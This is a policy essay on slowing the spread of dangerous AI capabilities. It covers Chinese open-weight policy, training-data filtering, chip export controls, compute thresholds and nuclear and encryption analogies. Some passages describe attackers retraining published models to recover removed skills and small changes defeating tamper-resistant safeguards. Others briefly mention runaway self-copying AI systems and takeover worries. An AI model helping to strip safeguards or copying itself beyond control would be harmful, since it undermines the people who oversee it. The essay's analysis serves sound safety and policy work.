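The Chinese government has more influence than the American government over the spread of strong open-weight models, because most of their developers are Chinese, but it has not settled on a policy. In a speech on July 17, 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. Chinese policy has long insisted on pursuing both development and security, even when they conflict.

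Cheung and Wang describe how China benefits from open weights. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which left it two years behind. Publishing the weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run the models offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. A director at Z.ai said the company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept its hosted service.

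Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials have so far found the risks acceptable. Webster thinks a crackdown over dissidents' use of the models is unlikely, though many people expect one, because China already checks the identity of internet users and watches what they post. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more plausible to Webster as a trigger. If so, China may restrict publication only after a serious attack, when the model involved is already on thousands of computers.

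A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a different reason why officials are calm. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with the largest models, and that the United States, which does, has better models of its own. That argument gets weaker every year as the models become cheaper to run.

There are several signs that policy is tightening. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a system with three tiers:

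- Developers of basic models would only have to register them.
- Frontier models would need a security review and would be subject to export controls.
- Developers would generally not publish models that affect national security.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted on October 1 that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable.

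Two weeks later, on October 16, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Models with at least 2 trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities could face restrictions, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. The draft would ban exports of AI models trained on sensitive national data and of technology for generating malware. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts hosted services and anything already public, and promises simpler licenses for open-source technology.

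The Chinese outlet Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* presents the change as routine and aimed at no particular country. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats it as a possible turn away from open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke's view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) falls between the two, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Later events fit Thorbecke's view best. Moonshot published the roughly 3 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the government was still collecting comments on the draft.

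The criteria in the draft are poorly suited to preventing misuse. A limit of 2 trillion weights would miss smaller models that later reach the same ability. A limit based on world-leading ability rises as the best models improve, so it would allow the release of models with a given dangerous skill once better models appeared. These limits make more sense as a way to protect China's position in the race with the United States.

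Chinese developers may close their models without being ordered to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its strongest ones. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models, partly because companies may not be able to afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away.

If every Chinese developer stopped publishing model weights now, the public would get new capabilities only slightly later. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 175 days behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A Chinese halt would therefore have added less than three months to the lag, though it might add more later because American developers also learn from Chinese models. A much longer delay would require both the United States and China to stop publication,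 and France's Mistral and others to follow. Even then, falling training costs would probably bring today's capabilities within reach of small companies in three to six years. Limits on publication can hardly keep those capabilities from the public for longer than that unless something else keeps training expensive or makes it illegal.

### Leaving dangerous skills out of the weights

A developer that does publish a model can still try to make it safer by never teaching it dangerous knowledge, so that there is none to recover. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights, and people can often get it out again.

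O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text that could help with biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering increased the computing needed by less than 1% and did not make the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant as models with older protections to later attempts to teach them the removed material. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it along with a question.

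This kind of filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents, though it would make the model less useful to a novice who didn't know what to look for. It is unclear how well the results carry over to a model like Kimi K3, which is about 400 times as large. A very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filter also offers little protection once another developer publishes an equally good model without it.

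Hacking ability is harder to filter out because it depends on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at breaking into software as Moonshot trained it further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), this ability came partly from security material mixed into the general training data and partly from security tasks in the later trial-and-error stage. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general programming tasks.

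The company then compared the published model with a version trained without these removals. Each had three attempts per task to build working attacks from recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the published one on 81.0%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate for a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. An attacker could make up for that with about 28% more attempts.

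Publishing the comparison was useful, and other developers should do the same. But removing the obvious material evidently does not remove a model's hacking skill. The published model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, and in AISI's December tests on simulated networks it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As a general rule, this would allow anyone to publish a model with any hacking ability three months after a closed model with the same ability became public. The delay helps defenders somewhat, but the rule doesn't limit how dangerous a published model may become.

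Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how company researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that the company rated as high risk. It outperformed other open-weight models at most slightly, and only in biology. Regulators could reasonably require a test like this before every major open-weight release, since it measures how dangerous a model could become after attackers modify it.

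Such a test can only cover the methods available when it is run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) found that small changes to the test were often enough to defeat protections that had seemed resistant to tampering. People will keep finding better ways to alter and use a published model for as long as copies exist, and they will have cheaper computers. OpenAI's result is good evidence about what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what one could do in 2035.

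## Can control of chips slow the spread?

Governments can try to keep AI training expensive by controlling the chips it runs on. Such controls can hold back, probably for many years, anyone who needs tens of thousands of chips at once. They do much less to keep a given capability from the public, because the number of chips needed to achieve it falls every year.

Chips are easier to control than files or ideas because they are physical objects that a government can count, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Epoch AI estimates that just five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Large data centers are also hard to hide. The largest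 one in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

### How the controls work

Export controls require sellers to get a license before shipping chips above a set performance level to certain countries or customers. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. They work at the point of sale, so a buyer in a permitted country can still pass the chips on.

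Customers can also rent computing power without owning a chip. Checks on cloud customers address this by requiring the data center's operator to identify each customer and its owners, and then to report or refuse certain customers.

A reporting threshold requires a developer to notify the government when it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. An American executive order of October 2023 set one and also required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still in force, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Both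 systems relied on what developers chose to report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither had an independent technical way to check whether the figures were accurate or whether a developer had left out a training run.

Features built into the chips could do some of that checking. To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company answers the Singapore server within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in China. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, only delay it, but can disconnect the chip so that the seller learns only that it is missing.

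A stronger feature would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital license. That would disable a stolen chip, but it would also let the license issuer, or anyone who hacked the issuer, shut down a foreign hospital's computers, which would give foreign customers good reason to buy other chips.

New features reach only new chips, but these could soon supply most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would make up about 6% of the world's AI computing power after three years. But the old chips would still exist, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year. On-chip features would therefore cover most of the computing power at the frontier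 fairly soon, but they might never cover the few hundred chips that a small group needs.

### American rules in late 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted the weights of closed models and set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May but did not formally remove most of it until November 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule in detail.

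The new rule closes a large gap that let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in other countries, even though they could not buy them. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers abroad to get around the restrictions on shipments. A seller now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer later. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop serving those customers.

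The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as harmless when they don't know enough about the company that designed it.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations, or about 760 H100 chips. Running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, somewhat less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without a license, enough computing power abroad to train a fairly strong model. It cannot simply split a larger job among data centers, because the rule adds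 together the capacity of linked sites.

Early signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China, where American officials can see less of it, and use foreign data centers mainly to run models.

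### What the controls have done to China

Chip controls seem to have limited how many people Chinese developers can serve more than how good their models are, since the best Chinese models trail the frontier by only months. Nobody knows how good those models would have been without the controls, so the small gap does not show that the controls failed. But the chip shortage is also one reason Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the controls may have given the rest of the world wider access to strong models.

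Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If the firm counts power the way Epoch AI does, that is equivalent to about 950,000 H100s, more than the Indiana data center holds. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records of a chip-smuggling investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia products, amid questions about whether American officials had mishandled it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

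The most prominent allegation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Because he said only that this use was "likely", his post did not settle whether Moonshot had trained K3 on the chips. Li reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (2026) that the government was investigating. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

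More detail emerged in November, when Bloomberg obtained financing documents for a rental deal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes 32 servers with banned B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells liquor. Moonshot denied any business relationship with the owner and disputed the documents. After Bloomberg asked about the documents, they no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export license.

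The documents date the deal to August, after K3's release, so these servers can't have trained it. At the usual eight per server, they would hold only 256 chips. The price is more informative. The rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated at 4.5 times the American rate. If training costs fall threefold a year, a developer paying 4.5 times the normal price can afford a given model about 1.4 years later than one paying the normal price. If they fall tenfold a year, the delay is about eight months. One disputed contract is weak evidence for the price of smuggled chips in general, and controls also limit how many chips a developer can get at any price. Still, a delay of around a year is plausible for a capability that doesn't need a huge number of chips.

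### A threshold that stays put and a target that shrinks

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. After five years, it takes 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The next table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of full speed, a developer would need to train it in 90 days, at that rate of progress and at a slower one.

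| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 2-fold a year | H100s | FLOP needed, falling 3-fold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 31 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since new algorithms seem to save less compute on small training runs. But the table doesn't account for future improvements in chips.

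A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss new models with this capability almost immediately, and the EU's threshold would miss them after about two years at the faster rate. To keep catching them, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the fifth year. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) already reported at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Most were harmless, and the regulator would have to examine many such models to find the few with this capability.

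*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that lowering the threshold is only part of the problem, because as training takes less compute, it also moves from large data centers that governments can monitor to small clusters that they can't. The paper concludes that controlling compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Developers can also stay below a threshold by using less compute in training and more when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. The EU AI Act's threshold does not count the compute used for inference. Someone who fine-tunes or enlarges an existing model can also reach frontier capabilities with less new training.

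### Forecasts of how many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many released models would exceed fixed thresholds. It projected the world's total AI computing, which grew by a median of about 4.1-fold a year, and subtracted the share used for inference and research. It then divided the rest among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The brackets in the table show the forecast's 90% ranges, and the last column gives the number of models Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025.

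| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | Counted by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | 33 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) | 2 |

The forecast for the lower threshold was almost exactly on course. Kumar and Manning's model gave 23 such AI models at the end of 2024, and the midpoint between that and their figure for the end of 2025 is 34. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that might have crossed the threshold. The count of two models above 10^26 is a little below the path to seven, but the numbers are too small for the gap to mean much, and one of the two estimates was speculative.

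Epoch AI's list ends there, so it can't be used to test the forecast for the end of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Epoch AI itself forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in its two more extreme scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030.

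These forecasts may prove too high for the largest models. One sign of this is that the largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that model was released in July 2025. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the figures. They have also put much of their computing power into experiments to find more efficient methods before they commit to a long training run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. If fewer models than expected cross the thresholds for that reason, regulators will have less work, but they should be just as concerned, because models have become far more capable in the meantime.

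A threshold can instead rise with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as that run, with no clear upward trend through 2028. A regulator could plausibly examine that many. But like China's proposed limit on world-leading models, a moving threshold would exempt models with today's most dangerous capabilities once the frontier had moved on.

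### Where large numbers of chips still matter

Chip controls are much better suited to frontier developers. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so any developer that wants to lead needs more and more chips. New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few companies that governments can identify. Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of these companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments could require them to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results with the people who must build defenses. Such oversight would not stop the capabilities from spreading, but the early warning could help more than the delay from chip controls.

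The number of chips also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run. If eight chips can run 100 copies of a hacking agent, a criminal group with eight chips can attack 100 companies at a time, and it would need 800 chips to attack 10,000. Chip controls therefore help most against mass hacking, fraud and runaway systems that try to copy themselves, and least against biological attacks, where one copy may be enough.

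This limit also weakens over time. Figures from Epoch AI imply that each unit of computing power can run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year ago. At that rate, in five years about 46 chips could run as many agents as the 800 do now. But defenders would get the same improvement, and an attacker would still be outnumbered if the big cloud companies used some of their millions of chips for defense.

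States that agree to limit AI could use chips to check on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying such agreements. Four of them specify a ban threshold for training compute, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Even this rule would not block a given capability indefinitely, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach it. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would come within reach of an unmonitored cluster in about seven years, or in 11 years if they improved twofold a year.

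### Scattered training, small models and Chinese chips

Developers usually train a large model in one place because its chips have to exchange results after every step. If a model has 100 billion weights and each exchange involves 100 gigabytes, an internet connection of one gigabit per second needs about 13 minutes per exchange, which is far too long if a step takes ten seconds. But if each site works alone for 500 steps before sharing its changes, the exchange adds only about 16% to the training time. Google DeepMind introduced such a method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. The next year, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

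That training run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Larger runs are harder because the exchanges grow with the model and the sites' separate changes fit together less well. Decentralized training also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Someone who needs 32,000 H100s still has to obtain them all, even if they are spread across 2,000 buildings. It mainly helps a government or company that already has many chips and wants to hide the training from satellites and inspectors. Sales records and location checks would still work against it, at least until the number of chips needed became small enough to escape notice.

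Small models are the more serious problem for controls aimed at the public. Hundreds of millions of people own gaming graphics cards, and a government could hardly license every owner. Chip controls can't stop people from running models that fit on a single card, since doing so requires neither a data center nor any chip that the controls cover.

Chinese-made chips could undermine the American controls. Huawei and Alibaba already make chips that can run Kimi K3, though China cannot buy the machines that the most advanced chip factories use. If China stayed five years behind in hardware, and the performance that a dollar buys doubled every two years, Chinese developers would pay about 5.7 times as much for the same computing power. With training costs falling threefold a year, that would delay them by about 1.6 years in reaching a given capability.

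The number of chips China makes may therefore matter more than their quality, and it is much harder to forecast. If Chinese factories still produced few advanced chips in 2036, American controls could continue to limit how many AI systems China runs and how large a model it trains. If they produced enough for China and for export, a country or company that the United States refused to supply could buy from China instead. Controlling the world's supply of chips would then require the agreement of both the Chinese and American governments.

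## Could lasting restriction of access work, and at what price?

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to control AI chips together, they could also try to keep everyone else from getting dangerous AI for decades. Such a restriction might last several years. To make it permanent, governments would probably have to control AI research and monitor ordinary people's computers, which would create other serious dangers.

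### The case for keeping dangerous AI scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for lasting restriction. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think rival states can deter one another, because a government that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its data centers. They argue that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to keep advanced AI from them.

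Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit technologies that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and to spread widely those that favor defenders. They leave the question open for technologies that favor attackers but would do only local harm. They put AI help with engineered viruses and attacks on infrastructure in the restricted group. A virus can spread faster than scientists develop a cure, and power and water companies often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

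Their plan for keeping these abilities from terrorists and small hostile states has three pillars:

- Compute security: governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that name each recipient, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be.
- Information security: developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. They would not try to stop the most capable states, which could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.
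- AI security: hosted services would block dangerous requests but give fuller access to verified users such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would share liability if someone used their model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. By one measure, developers have already published such models. In Reflection AI's tests, all 13 open-weight models beat the median expert's score on written questions about dangerous pathogens. A ban could still cover models that give effective help in a real laboratory, but governments would have to agree on how to measure that help.

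The United States and China have a selfish reason to cooperate, since neither gains if terrorists can start a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it also helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons.

The American and Chinese governments could go further and agree that only developers they license may build AI above some level of danger. Together they would have far more influence than either has alone, because American companies design most of the best chips and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Both governments would have an incentive to keep to the agreement because it would preserve their countries' lead over the rest of the world, though this would also give everyone else a reason to resist it.

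### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

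Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

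None of these steps limits what other countries or the public can get. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls.

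The Cold War gives a rough idea of how long an AI treaty might take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. If an AI treaty followed the new incident channel at the same pace, it would arrive in 2031. With training costs falling threefold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would by then cost about $4 million. A terrible attack might speed up the talks, but the model involved might already be public.

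### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In March 1963, when four had them, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

The scarcity of bomb material explains much of this. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but a country still has to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Under the 1968 treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work toward disarmament.

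American promises of defense also reduced the need for allies such as West Germany and Japan to build their own bombs. South Korea gave up a secret weapons program in the 1970s under American pressure. Some governments used force. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Great-power rivals can still agree on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. ABC News reports that in September 2026, after an American war with Iran had begun, the United States and China both said Iran should keep its commitment not to develop them.

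Nuclear non-proliferation has had failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Khan's customers still had to build plants and make the material, which took years and gave other governments time to notice. Someone who gets an AI model's weights doesn't face that delay, because the weights are the finished product.

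Nuclear controls have to restrain fewer than 200 governments, each with territory, trade and leaders that others can threaten, while controls meant to keep AI from terrorists would have to work on anyone with enough computing power.

### Why encryption escaped control

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The US government long controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Researchers at MIT published an encryption method called RSA in the late 1970s, but few people then had a computer that could run it easily. By the early 1990s, many did. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which quickly spread abroad.

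The government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann and dropped it in 1996. It also proposed that encryption products include a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages. Protesters printed the RSA code on T-shirts, and PGP's supporters published its code as a book, which people abroad could scan back into a computer. Companies could generally export only weakened encryption, with about a trillion possible keys. In 1997 a Berkeley student used about 250 computers to break a message encrypted at that strength in three and a half hours. By 2000, court rulings and executive branch decisions had removed most of the export controls.

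Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, use this history as a warning against restricting AI, because encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The history is good evidence that export controls on software fail once ordinary computers can run it. It is weaker evidence that the failure will turn out well, because encryption mostly protects people, and a program for emptying bank accounts would have been disastrous if it had spread as PGP did.

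| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Computing power, until about 1990 | Computing power, mostly for new capabilities |
| Cost of a fixed capability | Stays high | Fell quickly | Falls quickly |
| Making another copy | Needs more material | Almost free | Almost free for anyone with the weights |
| Legitimate users | Few need bomb-grade material | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
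| Whom controls must restrain | Governments | Anyone with a computer | A few developers at first, then almost anyone |
| Whom it helps most | Attackers | Defenders | Depends on the field |

At first, a new AI capability is somewhat like a nuclear weapon, because only a few organizations with huge facilities can produce it. Within several years it becomes more like encryption software, which many people can produce.

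### A bomb that needs less uranium every year

Toner's objection to lasting nonproliferation rests on this change. Toner imagines a bomb that needs less uranium every year. If it needed 25 kilograms at first and the amount fell threefold a year, then after eight years it would need less than four grams, roughly what a tonne of ordinary soil contains. Inspectors who began by monitoring enrichment plants would eventually have to monitor anyone with access to soil, including farmers.

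Toner accepts most of the case for worry: advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and society can't yet reliably stop them. But Toner thinks a serious attempt to deny access indefinitely would fail and would also damage freedom.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and governments want to keep it out of reach of someone with $10,000 for 30 years. By the earlier cost formula, the training cost could fall by no more than about 1.47-fold a year. Better hardware alone has cut training costs about 1.4-fold a year. Governments would therefore have to stop nearly all progress in training methods, or keep it secret everywhere, for those 30 years. Progress may slow on its own for small training runs, which would help somewhat.

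Lasting restriction would also require preventing every leak. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone published or leaked a model with this capability, the chance of getting through 30 years without either would be only 21%.

### The powers that enforcement would need

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. In their account, a measure is more extraordinary the more it:

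- restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated
- burdens people who are not responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making laws

In its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the government acted on a possible danger, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and did not publish its reasons.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every control. They call chip export controls modest and accept that limiting access may help briefly. But they expect a government that goes further to need ever greater powers. It might begin by requiring approval for releases, then ban open-weight models, restrict hosted services, and finally decide what researchers may publish or where they may travel. They argue that anyone who proposes such controls should say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair demand, and Hendrycks and colleagues only partly meet it. They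 would not require a government license to develop AI and want controls limited to catastrophic uses, but they don't explain what should happen once those uses no longer require many chips.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on nonproliferation and neglected other defenses. This is a strong reason not to rely on restriction alone, but a weaker reason to reject it, since governments can restrict access and build defenses at the same time.

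### What a delay is worth

Even a temporary restriction can be useful. Toner supports delaying the public release of new capabilities to give defenders time to prepare. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want little more than a delay of a year or two. They worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse, and expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. If they are right about the speed, most of Toner's objection no longer applies to their plan. Toner also admits that preparation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years.

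Supporters of strict controls can add that one catastrophe might cost more than the controls do. Suppose the controls cost $100 billion a year for ten years and cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 5 percentage points. They would save 500,000 lives on average, at $2 million each, which is far less than the value of about $13 million that American regulators often place on a life. If the controls cut the chance by only half a percentage point, each life saved would cost $20 million, which is more than that value.

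The answer depends on how much the controls reduce the risk, which nobody can measure well. The calculation also leaves out lost freedom. Governments might save more lives by spending the same trillion dollars on protection against disease.

### Watching everyone's computers

Once a dangerous model can run on a gaming graphics card, a government would have to monitor hundreds of millions of private computers to enforce a ban.

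Even a very accurate monitoring system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 300 million people own suitable computers, 1,000 of them are using a banned model to plan an attack, and the system wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people. It would flag about 300,000 innocent people, so at most one flagged person in 300 would be planning an attack. Officials would have to search the private files of at least 299 innocent people for each attacker they found.

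Encryption would make enforcement still more intrusive. Anyone can encrypt a model file before sending it, so an outsider can't tell it from other data. To find such files, governments would have to scan people's computers or demand the kind of backdoors they sought in the 1990s. Hackers might then use the same backdoors against banks and hospitals.

Bostrom considers an even more extreme remedy in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Everyone would wear cameras and microphones around their neck. Software would analyze the recordings and alert human officers if someone appeared to be making a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now and recognizes that it could help a tyrant. But he argues that some such system might be worth its dangers if the alternative were the near-certain destruction of civilization.

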